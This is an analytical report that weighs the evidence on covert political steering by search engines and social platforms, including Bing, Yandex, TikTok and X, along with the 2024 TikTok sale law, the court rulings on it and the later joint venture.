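With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met the test. Thirty were politically sensitive in China, and most of those belonged to current or former leaders. Of 120 randomly chosen names that Bing did suggest, 11 were politically sensitive. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is far below one in a billion.

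The results for names in English letters were harder to interpret. Most of the censored names were connected with pornography, and only 11 of 641 were politically sensitive in China, against 1 of 120 in the comparison group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and Bing might also have handled all Chinese names badly. Citizen Lab therefore compared only names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. All eight censored pinyin names were politically sensitive, against 18 of 120 uncensored ones, a difference with about a one in a million probability of arising by chance. Poor handling of Chinese names could not explain it, because the comparison names were Chinese too.

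Microsoft blamed a misconfiguration that may have affected "a small number of users", according to TechSpot's *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names in the US*, and said it had dealt with the problem. The day after receiving Microsoft's reply, Citizen Lab tested all 366 calendar dates. Bing offered suggestions for every date on the Canadian settings, but on the American settings it offered none for "june fourth", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the only date without suggestions.

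This is strong evidence of a political pattern, but not of a decision to impose it on Americans. The set of censored names changed over time, which suggests that the pattern reached Americans by accident. Citizen Lab compared 41 combinations of region and language and found that Bing's American suggestions resembled its Chinese ones more than those of other countries. The two versions may therefore have shared data, and searches by censored Chinese users might have influenced what Americans saw. But that would not explain why Xi Jinping's name was missing, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for their president. Citizen Lab also considered whether Microsoft wanted to please the Chinese government, or whether Bing's developers in China had applied Chinese norms by habit, but could not determine the cause.

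### Yandex and Google in Russia

On 3 September 2021, a Russian court forbade Google and Yandex, the country's leading search engine, to display results for "Smart Voting", a tactical voting project run by the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (2022) compared the top results for that query on both search engines and found that neither company fully complied. Google still ranked the opposition's own sites highly, while Yandex removed links to them and in some cases promoted conspiracy theories that matched the government's anti-Western line.

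The query, the country and the court order were the same, so this test rules out more rival explanations than most cross-platform comparisons do. The order explains the missing links but not the conspiracy theories, though those pages may have moved up simply because the opposition's pages were gone. In the twenty months after the anti-corruption protests of 26 March 2017, Yandex had already directed users to significantly fewer sites with information about the protests than Google did.

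In March 2022, DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) reported that a Yandex search for "Facebook.com" returned no results from a Russian internet address but did from an American one. Russia had banned Facebook, which explains the difference. These tests all concern people in Russia, so they don't show how Yandex treats its users in other countries.

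### Counting hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

In November 2023 TikTok answered accusations of anti-Israel bias by comparing its hashtag counts with Instagram's. A month later, the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) applied the same method to subjects that matter to the Chinese government. The institute, an American group that works with Rutgers University, took TikTok's counts from its advertising tools and Instagram's from its search page. Because Instagram had more users, the researchers expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for each TikTok post.

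| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture and American politics | About 2 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Palestinians | About 1.3 |
| Support for Kashmir | Less than 1/600 |

The report concluded that there was "a strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to China's interests.

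Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to two basic errors. The researchers had counted every post since each platform began, but Instagram dates from 2010 and TikTok's international version from 2017, so subjects that people discussed heavily in the early 2010s would look scarce on TikTok. The researchers had also ignored users' ages. The largest group of American TikTok users was 10 to 19 years old, while Instagram's was 25 to 34, and people who were students during the Tibetan protests of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet than people who were toddlers then.

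The platforms' different launch dates cannot explain the whole gap. If Instagram had received only two posts about Tibet for each one on TikTok since TikTok's international launch in 2017, about 95 percent of Instagram's posts about Tibet would have to predate that launch to produce the total ratio of 37.7. Matzko cites peaks of interest in Tibet in April 2008 and December 2016, but Instagram did not exist in 2008. Launch dates also explain little of the gap for slogans about the full-scale war in Ukraine or the Israel-Gaza war that began in October 2023, since both platforms were already running when those wars began.

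Differences between the audiences are a more serious problem, because nobody has calculated how much of the gap they would explain. Nationality matters as well as age. India has banned TikTok but not Instagram, so a very large group of people who might post against Kashmiri independence is missing from TikTok and may post about Kashmir on Instagram instead. The Kashmir figure is odd in any case, because the report lists more than 225 million TikTok posts under a single hashtag, #standwithkashmir, about ten times as many as under all the other political hashtags in its sample combined. The researchers doubted that this could happen without TikTok's knowledge, but an error in the counting tool seems at least as likely.

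The method also measures how much users post, not how TikTok ranks their videos. TikTok objected to NBC News that users, not TikTok, create hashtags, The Post Millennial reported. A hidden penalty that halved the audience for videos about Tibet would not change the number of those videos unless discouraged users stopped posting them. A low count could result from deleted videos or from a lack of interest.

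When TikTok told Canadian parliamentarians that outsiders had debunked the research, a member replied that the researchers had used TikTok's own method, according to the record on openparliament.ca. That is a fair complaint about TikTok's consistency, but the method was still flawed. A better study would have compared posts from the same months, as Matzko proposed. After the report appeared, TikTok disabled the counting tool, and the Network Contagion Research Institute said this made its results impossible to replicate.

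### What a new account finds

The institute's next study, *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025), conducted with psychologists at Rutgers, examined search results. The researchers created 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024 they used each account to search for one of four words: "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" or "Tiananmen". They aimed to collect the first 300 videos for each word on each platform and obtained 3,435. Two people independently labelled every video, and a third settled disagreements.

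| Share of results, four searches combined | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of the Chinese government | 8% | 47% | 29% |
| Favourable to it | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Neutral | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Irrelevant | 53% | 5% | 10% |

TikTok had the smallest share of critical videos for all four words, but favourable videos were no more common there than on Instagram. If somebody tilted TikTok's results, they did it by removing criticism and leaving irrelevant material in its place rather than by adding praise.

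Finkelstein and colleagues then tested an innocent explanation for TikTok's results, that its users prefer videos favourable to China and its search system returns what they like. On TikTok, critical videos averaged 113,767 likes and favourable ones 28,152, yet the searches returned about three favourable videos for each critical one. Instagram and YouTube users also preferred critical videos. Instagram returned twice as many critical videos as favourable ones, and YouTube returned similar numbers of each. The researchers concluded that commercial motives could not explain TikTok's results.

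This rules out the simplest commercial explanation but not a shortage of critical videos. Average likes don't measure how many such videos people have uploaded, so an honest search system would produce the same figures if TikTok had only a few and they happened to be very popular. TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" ran out after 158 videos, while the other two platforms each supplied 300. TikTok's users could have posted little on the subject, or something could have removed the rest. A stronger test would be to upload identical videos to all three platforms, with the same titles and from similar accounts, and record which ones each search found.

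TikTok dismissed an earlier version of the research in August 2024 as a "non-peer reviewed, flawed experiment", according to Radio Free Asia's *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*. The research has since been peer reviewed and published in a journal. TikTok also objected that fake accounts following a script do not reflect real people's experience, according to Tech.co's *As US Ban Looms, TikTok Accused of Being ‘Vehicle for Chinese Propaganda’*. That is true of what long-standing users see, as Finkelstein and colleagues concede, but it does not explain why the same script produced such different results on the three platforms. The researchers also concede that they did not register their plan in advance, and that the differences might result from a decision by ByteDance, pressure from Beijing or an unintended effect of the design.

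In a separate survey of 1,214 American adults, people who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more highly (a correlation of 0.33). The relationship weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for age, party and use of other platforms. A single survey cannot show whether TikTok raised people's opinion of China's record or attracted people who already rated it more highly.

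Polish researchers adapted the method in 2025. For *Algorithm Manipulation* (Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek, 2026), they used six new accounts to search TikTok in Polish twice a week for three months, recording the first 20 results each time. Only 1 percent of the results for Xinjiang were critical of China, compared with 77 percent of those for "Tiananmen Square massacre". For "re-education camps in China", 89 percent of the results were unrelated to the subject.

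The Tiananmen result counts against the theory that TikTok suppresses whatever Beijing censors. Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have "sacrificed" the subject to appear neutral, but if both missing and abundant criticism count as signs of manipulation, no result could count as evidence against it. The search wording may be a better explanation. People who search for "massacre" are looking for critical videos, while the American team searched only for "Tiananmen", which is also a tourist attraction. The American team also labelled ordinary news reports about the massacre as neutral.

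The Polish study covered only TikTok, so it cannot show whether a Polish-language search for camps would have returned better results on YouTube. Its total of about 9,600 results may include far fewer distinct videos, because three accounts each ran every search 27 times and the same video could be counted up to 81 times. The researchers could not say whether the ranking system or a large number of propaganda channels had produced the pattern. If Chinese state media upload more videos, the tilt comes from a user of the platform rather than its owner.

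### Matched accounts in the 2024 American election

A search test covers only people who search for a subject. Most TikTok viewing is in the "For You" feed, which responds to what each person has watched. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) tested this feed with hundreds of sock-puppet accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. It trained some on Republican videos and others on Democratic ones, then recorded what TikTok recommended. In 323 experiments between 30 April and 11 November 2024, the accounts watched about 394,000 videos.

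Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8 percent more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. This imbalance, which an even-handed system should not produce, appeared in all three states and persisted after the researchers controlled for likes, views, shares, comments and follower counts.

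Those controls make it less likely, but still possible, that the imbalance arose because Republican videos were more popular. TikTok also uses viewing time to rank videos, and outsiders cannot see that figure for other people's videos. If undecided viewers watched attacks on Democrats to the end more often, a system that predicts viewing time would recommend more of them without anyone instructing it to. ByteDance's interest is also less clear here than it would be for videos about Tibet. Donald Trump had turned against a ban on TikTok by March 2024, which gave the company a reason to prefer him, but this does not show that it ordered any change to the recommendations. The audit found an imbalance in the feeds of new accounts but did not establish its cause.

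### X before and after July 2024

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined Twitter's feed during the 2022 midterm elections and provides a useful starting point for work on X, from the months before Elon Musk bought the company. The ranking system affected how partisan and how reliable users' feeds were, but whom users chose to follow had a much larger effect.

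On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump the same day. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias* (2024), Graham and Andrejevic, two researchers in Australia, looked for a sudden change in engagement and found one in mid-July. Musk's posts then received 138 percent more views and 238 percent more reposts than before. Other prominent accounts in the sample also gained, but by less. In a second comparison, Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones but had no such advantage in likes or reposts.

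The method tests for a structural break, a date at which a series of numbers moves to a new level and stays there. Comparison accounts help separate a change in one account from a change across the platform. In an invented example, Musk's average rises from 10 million views to 24 million, while the average for other accounts rises from 1 million to 1.5 million. Musk's views have multiplied by 2.4 and the others' by 1.5, so his new average is 1.6 times what the general rise would explain.

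A break can show that something changed, roughly when, and for whom, and so refute a claim that nothing happened, but it cannot identify the cause when several possible causes share a date. An assassination attempt and Musk's endorsement of a presidential candidate would have drawn people to his posts even if every setting on X had stayed the same, and the ranking system would then have amplified that interest. The comparison accounts do not solve this problem, because none of them belonged to the platform's owner. Averages are also unstable when a few posts attract most of the attention. In the election data used in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the median post had 17 views and no replies, while the top 1 percent had at least 206 likes each.

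The difference between views and likes is more suggestive of a change in ranking. If Republican accounts had gained views only because the public liked them more, likes and reposts should have risen too. A change in ranking might produce extra views without extra reactions, but so could casual visitors following the news. Records of where each view came from would help distinguish these explanations. A jump confined to the "For You" feed, among people who did not follow the accounts, would point to ranking much more strongly than a jump in visits to the accounts' own pages.

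Evidence from inside the company is more decisive. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer, citing employees, reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Statistical tests of public data could not have revealed that number or the reason for it. Platformer's report makes a second intervention in 2024 more plausible but does not prove one.

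An experiment can separate the effects of a ranking system from those of the news, because users assigned to different feeds live through the same events. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed showed more conservative content and fewer posts by traditional news media. People who moved to it from the chronological feed became more conservative in some of their views, including on the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

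This is the best evidence that X's ranking changes both what people see and what some of them think. It does not establish that Musk intended the change, since a system that promotes whatever gets reactions might favour the same posts without his intervention. The lasting effect also complicates testing, because past recommendations have already shaped which accounts appear in the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds on an established account will therefore underestimate the ranking system's influence.

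### European data access and the Romanian election

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle with the platforms' own records. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request them from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding, security and purpose before sending the platform a formal request. Detailed rules for these applications, in effect since 29 October 2025, list data on recommendations and the results of tests of new features as examples of what researchers may request.

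Such records could show how often TikTok offered a video to users, as well as how many people liked it. Researchers could then tell whether critical videos were scarce or TikTok was penalizing them. However, the research must concern systemic risks in the European Union, which include risks to elections and public debate, so a study of users in Brazil would not qualify on its own. A platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Because the platform prepares the data itself, researchers would need an independent way to detect omissions, such as sock-puppet accounts whose viewing history they already know.

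Researchers have had difficulty getting access even to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had made their procedures for requesting this data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Commission's case on Romania concerns how TikTok handled election risks created by others, rather than covert steering by the company itself. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the government released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for him. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. It is examining whether the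 company properly assessed and reduced the risk that outsiders would exploit its recommendation system with coordinated or automated accounts, and how it handled political advertising and paid political content.

Opening proceedings allowed the Commission to gather more evidence, including by demanding information and carrying out inspections, but did not establish a breach. Even a decision against TikTok on these grounds would establish only that the company had protected its system badly, not that ByteDance had wanted Georgescu to win. The internal records could still help investigate steering, because they might show whether Georgescu's videos spread through fake engagement, genuine interest or a change that somebody at the company had made.

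## The TikTok sale law, the courts and the joint venture, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the United States passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American operations, with or without proof that the company had steered the feed. A year earlier, American officials had concluded that they could not reliably detect such steering even with the access TikTok offered under Project Texas. Their reasons became public when TikTok challenged the law in court.

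### Why the government rejected the draft agreement

David Newman, a senior national security lawyer at the Justice Department, attended the March 2023 meeting at which officials rejected the draft agreement and demanded a sale. He explained the decision in a declaration included in the record filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024). TikTok replied through Christopher Simkins, a security consultant who had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS. Simkins saw only the public version of Newman's declaration, parts of which are blacked out.

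ByteDance told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million lines for Microsoft's Windows and 10 million for the video-calling app Zoom. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code stayed the same, but ByteDance updated it regularly.

Simkins called the comparison misleading. Windows and Zoom are single applications, while the 2 billion lines covered everything on TikTok's servers as well as the app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for its first review, which Simkins thought feasible because reviewers run automated scans, compare borrowed open-source code with the public originals, and read only selected parts themselves. After the first review, they can concentrate on whatever has changed.

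A three-year review would cover about 1.8 million lines a day, and a 180-day review about 11 million, so software would have to do most of the reviewing. Automated scans are good at finding security flaws like those in Huawei's equipment. They are much less likely to find a political tilt, because an instruction that lowers the score of one category of video resembles the many instructions that lower scores for ordinary reasons. The iPhone app's modest size doesn't make a tilt easier to find, because the ranking takes place on the servers. The review's purpose was to prevent anyone, including ByteDance, from secretly manipulating the algorithm once it was running. Simkins wrote that it was not necessarily meant to inspect how the algorithm made its decisions.

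Newman's better argument concerned heating, in which TikTok employees manually boost a video, and did not depend on the amount of code. Viewers cannot see when this happens. Oracle could verify every line of the software that performs the boost and still not know whether an employee had chosen a video for commercial reasons or to please Beijing.

Simkins replied that heating would leave records. Each promotion campaign had an identification number, and TikTok U.S. Data Security, the subsidiary created under Project Texas, would have to approve the campaign before Americans saw the videos. Oracle and an independent monitor would check the records against TikTok's written policies, and the government could order an audit at any time.

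Such records would expose an employee who broke the rules. But if the rules allowed employees to boost newsworthy videos, an employee could consistently pick ones that suited Beijing without breaking any rule. An auditor would have to compare the subjects of many campaigns to notice the bias.

The feed would not show whether China was manipulating it either. Newman imagined that a hostile country had invaded an American ally and that videos criticising America's relationship with that ally were spreading on TikTok. Americans might like the videos, TikTok's staff might consider them newsworthy, or China might have ordered the company to promote them. The feed could look the same in all three cases. Researchers who count hashtags or run sock-puppet accounts face the same problem.

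CFIUS usually accepts conditions that somebody can check. If a Chinese company buys a business near a military base, for example, an agreement can bar Chinese citizens from the site and require entry logs and cameras. Newman argued that no comparable check existed for TikTok, because permitted and forbidden activities looked the same from outside. Chinese law also prohibits companies from disclosing their cooperation with law enforcement requests. The agreement would therefore have depended on trust in ByteDance, which the government lacked. The government could have suspended the app only for listed violations, such as running unreviewed code, and the list did not include concern about the algorithm.

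Simkins accepted for the sake of argument that the threat from ByteDance was high, and asked whether the company could still misuse TikTok if everyone carried out the agreement as written. Newman asked how the government would know if someone violated it. Simkins was right that Newman gave little reason to doubt Oracle's good faith. But even acting in good faith, Oracle could have missed a private request from a Chinese official to a ByteDance executive, because the agreement would have given it no way to monitor their conversations.

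### A law about control

The House of Representatives backed the sale bill by 352 votes to 65 in March 2024, and the Senate passed it by 79 to 18 in April as part of a larger spending package. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that its American operations had no continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

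The law applies according to who controls an app, which avoids the difficulty of proving intent but ignores how the owner behaves. It names ByteDance and TikTok and lets the president add other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It could therefore cover a Chinese-owned app with a fair feed, but not an American-owned app that secretly tilted its feed. The president can add only services that have more than a million monthly users and let people create, share and view content. Video platforms fit that description, but it is unclear whether chatbots do.

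### The evidence before the judges

TikTok, ByteDance and several users argued that the law violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them on 6 December 2024. Its opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), records that the government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

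The government relied on conduct in other countries, saying that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. The court's account of this claim gives no countries, dates or subjects. The judges noted that TikTok "never squarely denies" having manipulated content at China's direction, and found its silence striking. This is weak evidence, because lawyers may have other reasons to avoid a plain denial. Still, a denial would have been an obvious reply if TikTok could truthfully give one.

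The court also cited a Chinese Communist Party committee inside ByteDance. In 2022, the committee had at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers. It gave the party a way to pressure the company, but its existence does not show what the party asked for.

According to Newman's declaration, people with knowledge of TikTok's operations told investigators about an internal tool on Lark, ByteDance's workplace software, with policies that could trigger the suppression of content when a user wrote certain words. Some policies applied only to users in China, but others may have applied to TikTok users abroad. In or around 2022, TikTok was investigating whether anyone had ever used the policies in the United States. If the interviewees were right, ByteDance could suppress content by keyword. The declaration does not establish that anyone used the tool on Americans, and Newman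 did not report what TikTok's investigation found.

### How the two courts ruled

The D.C. Circuit assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech. Under this test, the government must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve its aims equally or almost equally well. The court found that preventing China from collecting Americans' data was a compelling interest by itself, and so was preventing it from covertly manipulating what they saw.

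TikTok called the fear of manipulation speculative. The court answered that judges should give great weight to the government's informed judgement on national security, even without concrete evidence that China would order censorship in the United States. It accepted the prediction that ByteDance "would try to comply" with such an order, but made no finding that TikTok had steered Americans.

The court also rejected the claim that the law was censorship. The law did not prohibit any opinion, because new owners could show Americans exactly the same mix of videos. The court thought the draft agreement would raise free-speech problems of its own by involving the American government in the daily operation of a major platform.

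On 17 January 2025, one week after hearing the case, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, but on much narrower grounds. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test, because protecting data is unrelated to the opinions people express on TikTok. Under this test, a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices found that the law met the test because TikTok collects data on 170 million Americans. They did not consider the classified evidence.

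TikTok had argued that the government's concern about content tainted the whole law. The Supreme Court did not decide whether preventing covert manipulation could justify the law, because it concluded that Congress would have passed it for data protection alone. An appeals court has therefore accepted covert foreign steering as a reason to force a sale, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on that point.

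The ban on cooperating over the algorithm was hard to explain as data protection, but the justices accepted the government's answer that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China. By that reasoning, a copy trained and run entirely in the United States might solve the data problem, but ByteDance would still have written the code, so the steering problem would remain.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but welcomed the Court's silence on manipulation. He wrote that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", since publishers constantly make choices they do not explain to readers. This is a serious problem for any law against steering, because a general ban on undisclosed editorial choices would cover every newspaper. The D.C. Circuit avoided the problem by focusing on control by a hostile government, but that approach does not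 cover private owners or friendly governments.

### Would disclosure have been enough?

TikTok and its users proposed disclosure or reporting requirements as a milder alternative to a sale. The usual American remedy for harmful speech is more speech, and a warning would let adults decide whether to keep using the app. The D.C. Circuit rejected the proposal in one sentence, agreeing with the government that disclosure cannot remedy covert manipulation. It also called it naïve to suggest that officials could counter manipulation with their own statements.

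A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, grudgingly accepted the point about disclosure but replied that disclosure does not remedy government censorship either. It warned against knowingly giving up free speech now to prevent a harm that might never occur. The loss of speech was more certain than the manipulation, which was a prediction. The government conceded that ByteDance could not realistically sell TikTok within the 270 days the law allowed, so the law amounted to a ban.

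Whether disclosure would work depends on what the company must disclose. A label warning that China may influence TikTok would not identify the videos that somebody had promoted or hidden. A duty to report every intervention would be more useful, but an owner acting on secret orders could omit those interventions. The government had already said it could not verify TikTok's compliance with the draft agreement.

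A requirement to publish detailed data regularly would be harder to evade. If TikTok had to report how often it offered each video to users, researchers could check those figures against their own sock-puppet accounts, though they would still miss small or narrowly targeted changes. The court did not consider this kind of requirement separately, although it would have restricted speech far less than a ban.

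### The joint venture

President Trump, who took office the day after the ban began, repeatedly delayed enforcing it for about a year, although the law provided for only one 90-day extension. In September 2025 Trump presented a plan in which Oracle would guard the data and the algorithm. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) pointed out that Oracle and TikTok had already spent several years and billions of dollars on similar work under Project Texas.

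Fortune (2025) reported that ByteDance signed binding agreements with three main investors in December 2025, and the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced its launch on 23 January 2026. Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, each own 15 percent. According to Particle.news' *TikTok Strikes U.S. Joint Venture to Avert Ban*, existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for others. ByteDance's share is just below the 20 percent at which the sale law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

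The venture is responsible for data protection, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. It licenses its copy of the algorithm from ByteDance. ByteDance kept advertising and online shopping, which produce the revenue. According to a memo described in Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations*, some American employees would work for a separate company still owned by ByteDance.

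| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Sale law, 2024 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's share of the American unit | All of it, under directors approved by the government | Too little for control | 19.9 percent |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it; Oracle hosts it | No cooperation with ByteDance on running it | Licensed from ByteDance; the venture promises to retrain it |
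| Review of source code | Oracle and a second inspector | No such safeguard | The venture's employees, with Oracle assisting |

The venture kept many of the safeguards of Project Texas under different owners. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, wrote that the venture looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years before. The change of ownership still matters, because under the draft agreement ByteDance would have owned the company that was supposed to resist it. Outside investors now hold most of the venture's shares and have their own money at stake.

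The algorithm is the weakest part of the arrangement. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, reported in December that it was still unresolved whether the algorithm would be fully under American control. A brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that had supported the sale law in court, argued that the deal probably broke that law, because ByteDance's continuing control of the source code might let it manipulate the app's content. The law supports this objection, since it bars cooperation with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. A defender of the deal could answer that licensing a finished copy is not cooperation in running it, but that answer is much less convincing if ByteDance also supplies updates.

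### What retraining would remove

The venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Retraining replaces the numbers a model learned from past behaviour, so it can remove a tilt that exists only in those numbers. In the earlier Hong Kong protest video example, retraining on complete viewing records would raise the predicted completion rate from 43 percent back to about 60 percent.

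Retraining would not remove a rule written into the surrounding code. If ByteDance's software also multiplied the score of protest videos by 0.7, the corrected prediction of 0.60 would become 0.42, almost what it was before retraining. The code review would have to find the multiplier. Retraining would not prevent employees from heating or removing videos either. If a separate model labels videos by subject and the venture keeps ByteDance's version, any bias in the labels would also remain.

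How engineers retrain the model also matters. They can start with random numbers, which discards everything the old model learned, or they can adjust ByteDance's numbers. Adjusting them is cheaper, but part of a tilt might survive, especially on subjects that seldom appear in the new data.

American data can also preserve the effects of past steering, because users cannot finish or like videos they were never shown. If the old feed hid most videos about a protest, the records would contain few views of them, and the new model might predict little interest in the subject. The venture could reduce this problem by first showing a small share of videos at random and training the model on the reactions.

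FDD noted that retraining on local data was also not new, because TikTok had already done it under Project Texas. The venture could show what the new retraining changed by scoring the same videos with the old and new models and publishing the differences by subject. Large differences on subjects sensitive to Beijing would deserve an explanation, though they would not prove earlier steering, because American viewers have different tastes from viewers elsewhere.

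### Senator Markey's questions

On 29 May 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who had opposed the sale law as rushed, wrote to the venture and to Oracle. In the letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) argued that the licence violated "the spirit, if not the letter" of the law and complained that Oracle had repeatedly refused to brief his staff. Four months after the deal, the public knew little more than that Oracle stored the data and would "assist" with reviewing the code.

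In his letter, Markey asked for copies of Oracle's contracts and for answers by 18 June. He asked whether Oracle's own employees would read the source code or only confirm that the venture had done so, and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally licensed. He also asked how many models the venture would retrain and with what data, whether those models included the main recommendation system, and when the new models would go into service. These questions matter because the promise to retrain "the algorithm" could mean replacing every model that affects the feed or only one.

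Markey also doubted that code review could find manipulation, especially if China hid it in an urgent security patch. Delaying such a patch leaves users exposed to attack, so reviewers are under pressure to approve it quickly. Markey's office, describing the letter to the venture, attributed the 2 billion lines of code to TikTok's algorithms, but in the court record that figure covers the whole platform and the app. The ranking code must therefore be smaller, though it could still be very large.

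Oracle, the venture's security partner, is again helping to inspect one of its own cloud customers, and it is now also one of that customer's largest shareholders. It would therefore lose money if it found something serious enough to shut the app down. But it also has reasons to inspect carefully, because it would suffer if somebody else found hidden code it had missed, and American courts and Congress can demand its records. Those reasons would be stronger if an inspector with no stake in TikTok also checked Oracle's work.

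### The government devices opinion

Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices in 2022, but in July 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the ban no longer applied. Techdirt, an American technology blog that had always considered the fear of TikTok exaggerated, mocked the opinion in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) for redefining "owned", since ByteDance still held 19.9 percent. It wrote that the official concerns had disappeared once Trump had in effect handed control of the app to friends.

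A legal opinion about who owns a company is not a technical finding about its software, so it provides no evidence for or against steering in the licensed algorithm.

Chinese commentators thought the reversal revealed the real motive for the restrictions. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites experts who said the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. The restrictions did depend on ownership, which was the explicit basis of the sale law, but that does not show that the security concern was a pretext. The government had argued all along that Chinese ownership created the danger, so relaxing the rules after a change of owner is consistent with its argument. The reversal is harder to defend if ByteDance's influence outlasted its majority stake, and Politico reported in October 2026 that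 the venture still depended on ByteDance. The venture has publicly responded to fears of Chinese manipulation by saying that its own employees review ByteDance's code and that it will retrain the algorithm in the United States.

### A change of owner

Some critics think the sale merely changed who might steer Americans. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argued that the deal significantly worsened the problems TikTok was most criticised for. The D.C. Circuit had reasoned that new owners could show the same mix of videos as before, but the law does not require them to. They could also favour their own businesses or political allies, and the First Amendment might protect that choice as editorial discretion. An investor backed by the government of Abu Dhabi can own 15 percent because the sale law does not list the United Arab Emirates as an adversary.

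The new owners still differ from the old one in ways that make steering easier to expose after it happens, though no easier to see in the feed. Chinese law can compel ByteDance to cooperate in secret, whereas the US Constitution forbids the government to dictate what a platform shows, although officials may apply pressure informally. The venture's staff and records are also in the United States, where courts can order the production of evidence and employees can talk to journalists with less risk.

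The sale also did nothing for users outside the United States. About 170 million of TikTok's more than one billion users are American, and ByteDance continues to serve the rest. Other governments could apply Newman's reasoning to American platforms. A regulator in Brazil or India cannot observe private conversations between American officials and the owners of X, Facebook or YouTube, and cannot tell from a feed alone why a video is spreading. If those difficulties justify a forced sale in the United States, they would support the same demand abroad, unless the other country trusts the American government more than the American government trusts China's.

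## Comparing chatbot answers across languages, countries, hosts and makers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had reportedly cost far less to develop than its Western rivals. People could use it in DeepSeek's app, developers could connect their own products to DeepSeek's servers, and anyone with powerful enough computers could download the weights and run the model themselves. By September, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. Journalists had already noticed that R1 avoided questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, and researchers began to measure how far the pattern extended.

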